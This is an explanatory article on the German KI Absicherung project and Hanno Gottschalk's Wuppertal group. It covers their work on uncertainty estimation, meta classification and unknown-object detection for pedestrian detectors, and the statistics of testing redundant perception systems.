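# Hanno Gottschalk and the KI Absicherung project on safe pedestrian detection

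## KI Absicherung and the Wuppertal group's part in it

KI Absicherung (German for "safeguarding AI") was a research project of the German car industry on the safety of neural networks in automated driving. From July 2019 to June 2022, carmakers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes used pedestrian detection in camera images as an example to try to establish how a manufacturer could show that a network performs a task safely enough. The mathematician Hanno Gottschalk and his group at the University of Wuppertal took part, working mainly on the narrower problem of how a network can signal that its output may be wrong.

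### Why a pedestrian detector is hard to check

Carmakers had prototypes for detecting pedestrians in the 1990s, and systems that warn a driver of someone in the car's path are now in series production, as Nagel recounts in *KI-Absicherung* (2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo. If a warning system misses someone, the driver may still brake. The Munich research institute fortiss explains in its project description, *KI Absicherung*, that a highly automated car has to be as safe as earlier systems even though no driver takes over in an emergency, and that the established ways of demonstrating safety do not transfer easily to machine learning.

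Those established ways start from a specification. Engineers write down what a function must do, program it, and test the program against the document. Gimm and Schicktanz argue in *KI Absicherung* (2022), the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), that city traffic scenes are too complex for engineers to program the rules by hand. So developers train a deep neural network on a large number of images in which the pedestrians are already marked. They can still write down the goal, and one of the project's examples was that the car detects every relevant pedestrian early enough to brake or swerve. But nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, so developers have no specification to check what the network has learned against. The closest substitute is the set of training images, which has gaps.

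A street scene helps explain the vocabulary. A car approaches a junction at dusk. A woman steps out from behind a parked van, a man pushes a bicycle along the pavement, a poster at the bus stop shows a life-size person, and a sofa has fallen off a lorry into the lane.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in the camera image and names its class, such as "pedestrian". It gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain the object, and the software usually drops boxes that score below a threshold. It is a false negative if no box remains around the woman, and a false positive if a "pedestrian" box remains around the poster figure. Lowering the threshold may restore the woman's box, but it also lets through more boxes around posters. In semantic segmentation, a related task, a network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every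 pixel. This gives the woman's outline but does not separate her from someone standing directly behind her.

The confidence score is only useful if it means what it seems to mean. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are correct: of all the boxes with a score of 0.8, about 80 percent should contain the object. In the notation of Küppers's *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the project, let P̂ be the score and M equal 1 if the box matches a real object and 0 if it does not. A detector is then calibrated if

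Pr(M = 1 | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of boxes as a group. It does not identify which boxes are wrong, and a pedestrian the network misses has no box and therefore no score to calibrate. A meta classifier is a small second model that uses measures of uncertainty to estimate whether each of the network's predictions is correct.

Uncertainty has more than one source. If the training images contained few people pushing bicycles at dusk, the network's uncertainty about the man is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited training data and the choice of model. More such images can reduce it. Grain in a dark camera image is a random effect in the input and causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training images do not remove. The sofa is a harder case because a network has to assign everything in the image to one of a few to several dozen classes, so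 the sofa may come out as a car or as road. Researchers call an object outside the classes used in training unknown or out-of-distribution.

Redundancy means using several of a car's subsystems for one task, such as a laser scanner alongside the camera, so that one can catch another's error. A safety argument, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The purpose of KI Absicherung was to produce a method for building such arguments.

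### Partners, money and structure

The project was the first to begin of four AI projects in a flagship initiative on autonomous and connected driving by the VDA, the German car industry association. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), a press release for the closing event in Berlin, puts the budget at 41 million euros, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action contributed 19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator.

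The 24 partners were four car manufacturers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers, among them Bosch, Continental and Valeo, seven technology companies, and eight research institutions, including the University of Wuppertal. The manufacturers, which would one day have to argue that their own cars were safe, thus helped work out what a good safety argument looks like. Bär's *KI Absicherung*, a participant's own account, also lists four external partners and various subcontractors.

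According to Nagel, KI Absicherung dealt with single AI functions, while VVM, a sister project in the VDA initiative, worked on criteria for the whole chain of functions in the vehicle. Nagel describes KI Absicherung's central aim as turning a "black box" into an ever lighter "grey box", meaning a module whose behaviour engineers can observe, assess and influence.

The consortium divided the work into five subprojects, which Gimm and Schicktanz describe package by package. One subproject developed pedestrian detectors, meant to represent the state of the art, on which the rest of the consortium could try out safety methods. The detectors were all deep neural networks that worked on image sequences from a single camera. The subproject's members extended them with depth data, to place pedestrians in three dimensions, and with estimates of body posture.

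The subproject on synthetic data supplied the images these detectors needed. Its members built a chain of tools that turned a formal description of a traffic scene into simulated sensor data. The simulation already holds the position of every pedestrian, so developers can check a detector's output without marking the images by hand, as they would have to with photographs. One work package searched for corner cases, situations in which the detector gives an inadequate result although a correct one could have been expected. The same package collected and ranked all the other subprojects' requests for new images. The members also investigated whether synthetic images can replace real ones, and developed a way to compare datasets of different quality.

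Once the detectors and images were available, the subproject on methods and measures could assemble a toolbox of techniques. Its members sorted these by how much access to the network each one needs: some alter the network, some read its internal states, and some use only its inputs and outputs. A further work package combined the techniques, and another looked for metrics that measure safety reliably.

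The results went to the subproject on overall safety strategy, where engineers gave a structured description of the possible scenes at an urban junction, set safety goals and used the methods as evidence in an example safety argument. They assumed that a pedestrian detection network is hard to defend as safe without additional measures, and they did not set out to prove any particular detector safe. The remaining subproject handled management, publicity and contacts with standards bodies.

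The partners had 36 months and worked on nearly every step from detector to safety argument in parallel. Nagel's list of milestones puts the first versions of the detectors in month 6 and full operation of the image-rendering pipeline only in month 9. First versions of the safety methods were due by month 18, and a first set of network requirements derived from the safety goals by month 24. To coordinate the work, the partners defined 147 results in advance and recorded the dependencies between them in a matrix. The results included 81 documents (such as requirements, evaluations and guidelines), 31 software items and 11 trained networks.

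### The group at Wuppertal

Gottschalk works on mathematical modelling and the safety of AI. He has a doctorate in mathematics and previously did research on quantum field theory. He was associate professor for stochastics at Wuppertal from 2011 to 2023 and has been professor for "Mathematical Modeling of Industrial Life Cycles" at TU Berlin since April 2023, according to *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by MATH+, the Berlin mathematics network to which he belongs.

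Gottschalk's interest in the errors of neural networks predates the project. In April 2019, less than three months before it began, he gave an interview that the University of Wuppertal published as *Artificial intelligence is not a replica of human intelligence*. He said his group was mainly concerned with the faults of AI and the limits of its use, and that he considered it problematic to use AI where safety is at stake without understanding these more precisely. Still, he thought that in five to ten years, under controlled conditions, he might be able to nap in a self-driving car on the motorway between Bochum and Wuppertal.

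The ministry funded the university's share under grant 19A19005R. Each partner's grant had the same number with a different final letter. The university reported to the ministry in *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* ("partner-specific final report"), a 38-page document in German by Gottschalk, Stefan Bracke, Dominik Brüggemann, Robin Chan and Tobias Riedlinger, dated 23 November 2022. The TIB, the science and technology library in Hanover, added it to its repository only on 10 March 2026.

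*Uncertainty Quantification and Resource-Demanding Computer Vision Applications of Deep Learning* (Burghoff, Chan and colleagues, 2022) surveys the group's recent research more broadly. It was written by seven Wuppertal researchers, including Gottschalk. The survey starts from the view that a network errs with a certain probability and should therefore report how reliable each prediction is, so that a car can drive more defensively when uncertainty is high. It covers detecting unknown objects, transferring networks between simulated and real streets, choosing images for human labelling, and designing network architectures automatically.

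Not all of this is KI Absicherung's work. The funding note lists the project, with its grant number, as the source of part of the funding. It also lists KI Delta Learning, another federally funded project on AI for automated driving, and a regional programme. It does not link individual results to any of them.

The experiments on simulated streets are the most relevant to the project's plan to train with synthetic images, although Burghoff and colleagues used other data, namely public photographs of German streets (the Cityscapes dataset) and images from two simulation sources. They trained a segmentation network on simulated images alone. They then trained a second network to redraw real photographs in the style of the simulation, and tuned it with a few labelled photographs so that the first network could segment the redrawn pictures. They measured performance by mean intersection over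 union, which divides the pixels that prediction and truth share in each class by the pixels that belong to either, and averages the result over all classes. Depending on the number of labels, the method narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by 18 to 30 percentage points. The overall score still reached only 28 to 39 percent, in part because they trained everything from scratch to keep prior knowledge of real photographs out of the comparison. They recommend ordinary training on labelled photographs once more of these are available.

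They also used the network's uncertainty to choose which images people should label next. This beat random selection when labelling was counted in images, but not consistently when it was counted in boxes. That limits the method's usefulness, because the cost of labelling rises with the number of boxes.

Gottschalk was first author of the final report and co-wrote many of the papers, but the reference list in Burghoff and colleagues shows that several people developed the group's methods. Matthias Rottmann, who did not co-write the final report, was first author of the 2020 paper on meta classifiers for segmentation. Chan was first author of the 2021 paper on unknown objects, and Riedlinger of one from the same year on measuring epistemic uncertainty in object detectors. Gottschalk co-wrote all three. Marius Schubert, Karsten Kahl and Rottmann developed the group's meta classifier for object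 detectors without him.

Gottschalk also edited *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Springer, 2022) with Tim Fingscheidt and Sebastian Houben. The book contains several chapters by project participants. Its opening chapter, a survey of practical methods for AI safety, has some forty authors, including Rottmann but not Gottschalk.

Fabian Küppers's thesis on calibration is less closely connected to Wuppertal. Küppers did the research within KI Absicherung at the Ruhr West University of Applied Sciences, under Anselm Haselhoff and in cooperation with two industrial firms. He submitted the thesis at Wuppertal in early 2023, with Gottschalk as first examiner. He tested two widely used detectors on public photographs and found that their scores tended to be miscalibrated, both for an object's class and for its position and size.

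Such errors are partly systematic, so they can be corrected after training. The simplest method, histogram binning, sorts boxes into bins by score, measures what share of the boxes in each bin are correct on a separate set of labelled images, and replaces the score with that share. Küppers extended this and other methods so that the correction also depends on a box's position in the image and its size. He then passed the corrected values to a tracker, a program that follows each object from one video frame to the next, and tracking improved significantly. However, the correction depends on the labelled images, and a detector that is well calibrated on those may be overconfident again on a street that looks different.

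## Experiments on wrong detections and unknown objects

With funding from KI Absicherung, Gottschalk's group ran two experiments on identifying individual errors, which calibration cannot do. The group looked for incorrect bounding boxes around familiar objects such as pedestrians in one experiment and for objects of an unknown kind in the other. The experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used public photographs rather than the project's synthetic images.

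### How meta classification works

Both experiments rely on a meta classifier, the small second model that classifies a network's predictions as correct or false. To build one for a detector, researchers run the trained detector on images in which people have marked the objects. They compare each predicted box with the marked ones by intersection over union, here computed from the areas of two boxes instead of from pixels. A predicted box that overlaps a marked object enough counts as correct, and any other predicted box is a false positive.

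For every box, the researchers also record numbers that may indicate an error, such as the score, the box's size, or how much the output varies when they disturb the network slightly. They fit a small model that turns these numbers into a probability that the box is correct. Computing the numbers and applying the fitted model don't require marked objects, so the software can do both in a moving car.

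The detector stays the same, but in the last step the software now drops boxes with a low estimated probability instead of those with a low score. It might keep a box around the woman at the junction although its score is only 0.05, and drop the box around the poster figure despite its score of 0.6. A variant called meta regression instead predicts the intersection over union, which measures how well the box fits.

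### Gradients as a sign of error

Such numbers often come from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, while the software runs the same image through the network several times and measures how much each box varies between runs. If the box around the man with the bicycle changes a lot, the prediction depends on details that training has not settled, and researchers interpret this as epistemic uncertainty.

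Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, proposed a different source. During training, a loss function L compares the network's output ŷ with the marked truth y and gives a number that grows with the error. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights w shows how training would change each weight to reduce that error:

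g = ∇L(ŷ, y)

The gradient tends to be small when the detector's output is right, because there is little to correct, and large when it is wrong. No labels are available on the road, so Riedlinger and colleagues treat the detector's own box as correct and compute how strongly training on it would change the weights. They take a large gradient as a sign that the box may be wrong.

This does not work directly for an image with several objects. If the "truth" is a single box b and the software compares it with the detector's whole output, the loss penalises every other box, including the correct ones. Comparing b only with itself does not help either, because the position and size match perfectly and their part of the gradient is zero.

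The solution uses boxes that a detector normally throws away. A detector first produces a very large number of raw boxes, usually 100,000 to a million, and many of them lie on the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes its close neighbours. Riedlinger and colleagues call these neighbours candidate boxes: they have the same class as b, a minimum score, and an intersection over union with b of at least 0.5. The gradient for a single box is then

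g(b) = ∇L(cand(b), b),

where cand(b) is the set of candidate boxes and b, in the second place, counts as fixed. A box whose neighbours differ from it in position or class therefore tends to get a larger gradient.

A gradient has one component per weight, far too many for a small model. The researchers used only the last two layers and computed separate gradients for the position, score and class parts of the loss. They reduced each gradient to six numbers: its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and two measures of length. For YOLOv3, one of the detectors they tested, this gives 36 numbers per box.

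A weakness of the method is that the class part of the gradient is small whenever the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, whether that class is right or wrong. In the published version of the paper, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023) show that, for classification, the average gradient is larger for wrong predictions than for right ones exactly when gradient size and the probability of an error are positively correlated. Earlier experiments had found such a correlation, but it is not guaranteed for a particular image. For example, a detector that confidently mistakes the poster figure for a pedestrian may produce a small gradient.

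### The pedestrians in KITTI

The group tested the method on three public datasets. The most relevant is KITTI, a collection of street images. They trained the detectors on about 5,500 of its images and kept 2,000 for evaluation. They compared the method with Monte Carlo dropout, using 30 samples per image, and with MetaDetect, the group's earlier set of measures, which directly describes how the raw boxes around an object differ.

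Riedlinger and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct box ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, the rate was 96.5 percent with the plain score, 97.6 with dropout, 98.0 with gradients and 98.6 with all the measures combined. On the other two datasets, which contain everyday photographs, dropout did slightly better than gradients by this measure. The combination was best on all three datasets, so the gradients contain some information that the other measures lack. The meta classifiers were also better calibrated than the score. When the researchers sorted KITTI boxes into ten bins by confidence, the largest gap between confidence and the actual share of correct boxes was 35 percentage points for the score, 9 with gradients and 4 with dropout.

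These figures cover all classes. For pedestrians, of whom the test images contain 1,152, the researchers moved the threshold step by step and counted both kinds of error:

| Condition | Plain score | Dropout or gradients | All measures combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, if at most 50 false negatives are allowed | about 1,200 | 600–700 | about 450 |
| False negatives, at about 1,100 false positives | more than 50 | almost none | almost none |

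The plain score nevertheless had the lowest total, about 350 errors of both kinds. Meta classification therefore helps only if a missed pedestrian counts for more than a false alarm. That is a reasonable assumption for a car, but false alarms are also a problem, and even the combined measures left roughly one false pedestrian detection for every four or five images.

The "almost none" count also leaves out any pedestrian for whom the detector proposed no box, so it does not show that the detector found nearly all 1,152 people. The researchers started from boxes that the detector had proposed with a score of at least 0.0001, and a meta classifier cannot recover a pedestrian who has no box. In the 2023 version, the corresponding axis of the plot is labeled "Meta False Negatives", so the count appears to consist of correct boxes that the filter rejects. Riedlinger and colleagues state that the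 method creates no new boxes, although they also describe the count as pedestrians whom the detector misses.

The 2023 version reports smaller gains, at a different point on the curve. With about 100 false negatives allowed, gradients produced nearly 100 fewer false positives than the score, and all measures together produced about 250 fewer. The measures now included an ensemble of five separately trained networks whose outputs the software compares. The advantage grew when fewer false negatives were allowed and shrank when more than 200 were allowed.

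A stronger detector also left less room for improvement. Cascade R-CNN was among the ten best detectors on a public ranking at the time. On the everyday images of the COCO dataset, its score alone ranked boxes correctly 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.0 percent for gradients alone and 94.8 percent for gradients with MetaDetect.

The added computation was moderate. On the same graphics card, YOLOv3 processed 43 images per second by itself, 35 with gradients from the last layer, 31 with dropout and 9 with the ensemble.

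A more serious limit is that the researchers never tested the meta classifiers on unfamiliar streets. They fitted the classifiers on part of the 2,000 evaluation images and tested them on the rest. According to the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023), KITTI contains 21 street scenes and the group split the labelled images at random, so the training and test sets can contain pictures of the same scene. In 2021 Riedlinger and colleagues themselves warned of the method's "low technology readiness level". They noted that a meta classifier adds another way for the system to fail, possibly with fatal consequences, and called for extensive testing, including under changed conditions, before anyone uses it in an application.

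### Later work on uncertain boxes

Dropout and ensembles are still the usual points of comparison. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) describes them as two of the most widely adopted methods, but their computing time rises in proportion to the number of runs. The paper's alternative works for DETR, a newer type of detector, and obtains several sets of boxes in a single run. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses both methods as baselines for 3D object detectors and studies them under changed conditions, which the KITTI experiment left out.

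Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, start from the practical constraint that developers can no longer change a driving detector once they have tuned it to meet its safety requirements. Dropout is poorly suited to this situation because it needs a network trained for the purpose. It also measures the uncertainty of an average over many runs, and that average generally differs from the output of the network the developers tested.

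An existing alternative estimates how far the trained weights could plausibly vary and calculates how this would change each output. It needs a separate backward pass through the network for each of the nine values that describe a three-dimensional box (position, size, orientation and speed). Zhang and colleagues instead make a fixed number of small random changes to the weights and measure how the boxes change, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of boxes. Their method also leaves the original output unchanged, as Riedlinger's gradients do.

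None of these methods guarantees an error rate. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, write that MetaDetect and gradients say much more than the score about whether a box contains an object, but lack theoretical guarantees. Their own approach extends a technique called conformal risk control. The developer first chooses a loss for each image, for example the share of objects missed, with a maximum value B. A parameter λ makes the output more cautious as it rises, for example by keeping more boxes. On n labelled images, the software then looks for the smallest λ for which

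(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate the developer is prepared to accept. The extra B allows for the worst possible result on the next image. With 999 images, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the losses may add up to at most 49. The expected loss on a new image is then no higher than 5 percent, whatever detector is underneath.

The guarantee requires the new image to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if the street, the weather or the camera changes. It also holds only on average over images, not for a particular pedestrian. Andéol and colleagues suggest using uncertainty measures such as gradients in their method, so that it widens the safety margin mainly for uncertain boxes.

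### Training a network to be unsure about unknown objects

The sofa in the lane is a different problem, because the network has no correct class for it. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020, revised 2021), Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained a segmentation network to spread its probability over all classes for unfamiliar objects.

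They measured this spread by entropy. If f(j) is the probability the network gives to class j at a pixel, the entropy is

E = −Σⱼ f(j) log f(j).

A pixel's entropy, divided by its maximum, runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. With the 19 classes used here, a pixel with a 90 percent probability of "car", and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, has a value of about 0.2. The software marks a pixel as unknown if its entropy reaches a threshold t.

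An ordinary network often gives unknown objects low entropy. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained one with a loss in two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · mean[−log f(y)] + λ · mean[−(1/q) Σⱼ log f(j)].

The first mean is over street images from the Cityscapes dataset and rewards the network for recognising the correct class, y. The second is over images of other things and is smallest when the network gives all q classes the same probability. The weight λ, which is between 0 and 1, balances these two aims, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

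The other images came from COCO. The researchers removed all pictures with people, cars or anything else that Cityscapes has a class for, which left 46,751. In each of four rounds of training, they mixed 297 of these with the 2,975 street images. In an earlier attempt, they had used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes itself, and the network became worse at finding unknown objects in other photographs.

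The test set was LostAndFound, 1,203 street photographs with small obstacles on the road, such as crates, balls and tyres. One measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel of an unknown object has higher entropy than every other pixel. Retraining raised this area from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with 0.55 for Monte Carlo dropout. Mean intersection over union on the ordinary classes fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. With a weaker network, the gain was smaller (from 0.36 to 0.51) and the drop larger (from 0.80 to 0.76).

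Entropy is also high elsewhere, for instance at the edges of familiar objects, so a low threshold produces many false alarms. The second step removes them. The software groups neighbouring marked pixels into segments and describes each segment by 83 numbers, such as its size and average entropy. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then estimates whether the segment belongs to an unknown object.

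The best result for the original network without a filter was 1,242 errors. The full method reduced this to 598, and the number of overlooked objects fell from 1,084 to 308. The paper's error counts for different thresholds show how much each step contributed:

| Network | Meta classifier | Threshold | False alarms | Overlooked objects | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
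| Original | no | 0.3 | 7,349 | 218 | 7,567 |
| Original | yes | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained | no | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Retrained | yes | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Most of the improvement came from the meta classifier. Applied to the original network, it alone reduced the total number of errors to 714, eliminating 528 of the 644 errors that the full method eliminated. Without it, the original network overlooked only 218 objects at a threshold of 0.3, fewer than the full method, but produced 7,349 false alarms. The meta classifier made this low threshold usable by discarding nearly all the false alarms, though it also discarded some real objects. At that threshold, retraining then reduced the remaining false alarms from 412 to 290 but did not reduce the number of overlooked objects.

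The researchers counted an object as found if a single marked pixel touched it, which is a generous rule. As with KITTI, they fitted and tested the meta classifiers on the same dataset, each time holding back the segment being judged. The retrained network had not been trained on LostAndFound, but the meta classifiers used to filter out its false alarms had been fitted on other segments from that dataset.

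### Newer methods for unknown objects

In 2022 Burghoff and colleagues could still describe entropy training as one of the best methods on two public benchmarks. Later methods have scored highly on related tests. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs with unusual objects on roads. The best method reached 95 percent in average precision, a measure closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve. The images differ from those in LostAndFound, so this figure does not show how much methods have improved since 2020.

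Many recent methods use foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of images, to avoid any special training. Using such a model does not guarantee a better result. In the same ranking, the paper's own method, which uses a foundation model without further training, reached 50 percent, while an older method that also needs no special training reached 86 percent.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, look for the road instead of the unknown object. Hueger and Maag had previously published with Gottschalk. The software gives SAM 2, a general segmentation model, three points near the bottom of the image as examples of road and two near the top as examples of what is not road. It then marks areas within the road where SAM 2 has low confidence as possible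 obstacles.

As in the Wuppertal experiment, this first step produces false alarms, for example at manhole covers and lane markings, and a second step filters them segment by segment. Instead of a meta classifier, the filter uses a second pretrained network that estimates depth from the single camera image. The software keeps a segment only if its depth differs enough from that of the surrounding road, so it can keep a sofa, which stands out from the road surface, and discard a manhole cover.

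Varghese and colleagues report strong results on benchmarks that focus on the road, without training on unknown objects. But the fixed points rely on a typical forward-facing camera, and an obstacle close to the car can cover a point that is supposed to show the road.

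## Why test data alone cannot prove safety, and what redundancy adds

Even a car that catches many of its own errors will miss some, and its manufacturer has to show that the missed errors are rare enough. An ethics commission at the German transport ministry wrote in 2017 that automated driving should be approved only if it can be expected to at least reduce harm compared with human drivers. The most direct evidence would come from a test large enough to determine, by counting failures, whether they are rare enough.

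Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, argue that such a test is nearly impossible because it needs too much labelled data, and they examine whether redundancy could make the test smaller. The paper is chapter 2 of the 2022 book that Gottschalk co-edited. In the acknowledgment, they thank the ministry for funding "as a part of the Safe AI for Automated Driving consortium" and give the Wuppertal group's grant number, but they do not use the name KI Absicherung.

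### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is about e^(−np) when p is small. This drops to 5 percent when np = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For 99.99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2. At 95 percent confidence, a single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7.

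Suppose a perception system must fail no more than once in 100 million trials. Showing this directly takes 300 million trials without a failure.

The car industry already uses this formula in ISO 21448, its standard for hazards that arise without a technical fault. The standard applies the formula to automatic emergency braking in an example that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. The example uses 67 percent, and raising it to 99 percent would make the test drive more than four times as long.

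### What a direct test would cost

Gottschalk and his co-authors start from German traffic in 2019, when 3,046 people died on the roads, or 4.0 per billion kilometres. They convert this into a number of camera images (frames) that people would have to label:

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Frames tested | one every 10 m | one every metre |
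| Factor for statistical evidence | 3 | 9.2 |
| How much safer than a human driver | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the permitted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros in the cheapest case, a third of Germany's economic output that year. In the most demanding case, the images would take up 23,000 exabytes, compared with 33,000 for the entire internet in 2019.

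Gottschalk and colleagues call several of these factors "ad hoc" and ask for more research and public debate on them. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 15,000, so the table gives an order of magnitude at best. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly a hundred, which would bring the lowest cost down to about 12 billion euros.

For a direct test, the authors would also label frames without other road users, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a person would have considered harmless. Leaving these frames out would save money, but it would assume they are safe, which is part of what the test is supposed to show.

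### What redundancy saves, and what correlation takes back

Suppose the car instead has two perception subsystems and brakes if either one detects a pedestrian. It misses the woman at the junction only if both subsystems miss her. If each fails at rate p and their errors are independent, both fail together at rate p × p. Two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 trials (10⁻⁴) would therefore reach the required 10⁻⁸ together, and showing the rate for each takes only about 30,000 trials. Keeping 95 percent confidence for the pair raises this to about 37,000 each.

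In the Wuppertal calculation, two independent subsystems cut the lowest estimate from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, and three cut it to 1.5 million. Even the highest estimate falls to 2 billion with three subsystems. The authors write that these numbers "look almost realizable", given the money at stake. However, a car that brakes whenever any subsystem reports a pedestrian also brakes for every subsystem's false positives.

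The larger problem is that dusk makes the woman hard to see for both subsystems. The correlation ρ measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the subsystems always fail together. For two subsystems with the same failure rate,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is about 10⁻⁶. Even this small correlation makes it about a hundred times more likely that both subsystems fail together than if their failures were independent. Once one subsystem has failed, the other fails with a probability of about 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

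To get back to 10⁻⁸, each subsystem would have to fail only about once in a million trials, and testing that takes 3 million trials per subsystem. Redundancy still reduces the required testing, but by a factor of about 1/ρ, here 100, instead of 10,000. In the Wuppertal figures, a correlation of 0.01 means that at least 37 billion frames must be labeled for two subsystems and 5 billion for three.

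To get the full saving, a manufacturer would have to prove that the correlation ρ is no larger than about p. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, even if the true correlation is exactly zero, the number of trials needed is between 2.7 and 13.8 divided by the tolerated joint failure rate. In the illustration that is at least 2.7 × 10⁸ trials, practically the same as the direct test. Checking that joint failures occur no more than once in 100 million trials takes a test of about that size.

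### Experiments on shared errors

The researchers then measured how strongly the errors of real networks are correlated. They trained pairs of small networks on standard sets of tiny images, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. They varied the training data, the architecture (by adding a layer) and the method of setting the starting weights.

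| What differed between the two networks | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Starting weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only separate training data made a clear difference, and it also lowered accuracy, from about 91 to 90 percent on EMNIST and from 72 to 66 percent on CIFAR10.

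The correlation also depended on how uncertain the networks were. The researchers sorted the images into eight groups by the entropy of the two networks' outputs. The correlation was 0.99 or 1.0 in the group with the lowest entropy, but fell to around 0.25 in the group with the highest entropy when the training data differed. When one network made a confident error, the other almost always made an error too, so a second network of this kind gives little protection against such errors.

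Next, they changed the loss function to penalise a network for assigning high probability to the other network's wrong answer. On EMNIST, a light penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5 percent. A very heavy penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91 to about 72 percent. With five ordinarily trained networks, at least one was right on 96 percent of the images, whereas independent networks of the same quality would have reached practically 100 percent.

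To imitate different sensors, the researchers used 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits, and showed each of five networks the same digit from a different angle. This worked better than anything else they tried, giving a mean correlation of 0.24 without any special training. The heaviest penalty reported lowered it to 0.15, but four of the five networks then got most digits wrong. The researchers estimated that even their lowest correlation would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

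These experiments are weak grounds for a number that applies to cars. The networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 30 percent of the images, whereas a redundant car would need subsystems that fail perhaps once in many thousands of trials. A correlation measured at one error rate may not hold at another. A badly written letter may also be unreadable for any network, which would inflate the correlation. Five views of a digit are still the same kind of data, unlike a camera image and a radar echo. The paper describes the results as preliminary and not directly applicable to sensors that differ physically. The experiments do show that training networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

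### The more hopeful calculation

Berk, Kroll and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi had been more optimistic. Their 2017 paper, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, models three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, so the system errs only if at least two sensors err at once. The target is one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. If the sensors' errors are independent, 40 hours of error-free driving are enough to test each sensor. With a correlation of up to 0.0001, the test takes up to 5,900 hours, which is still feasible. With complete dependence, it takes 19.2 million hours, the same as for a single sensor.

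These times are about a third shorter than the 3/n rule gives. Berk and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which combine the test data with a prior assumption about the error rate. Betschinske and colleagues object that this prior favours rates close to zero, and that a change of statistical method does not by itself justify a shorter test. The objection hardly affects the argument for redundancy, because redundancy could reduce the testing time by factors of thousands.

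A German follow-up by Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, applied the idea to a target of one error in a billion hours. A direct test would take about 2 billion hours. With three independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, each sensor is allowed about 1.5 errors per thousand hours, which a test of around 1,000 hours can show. Berk and colleagues admit that independence is questionable, but they expect the dependence between radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner) to be weak because these sensors measure in physically different ways.

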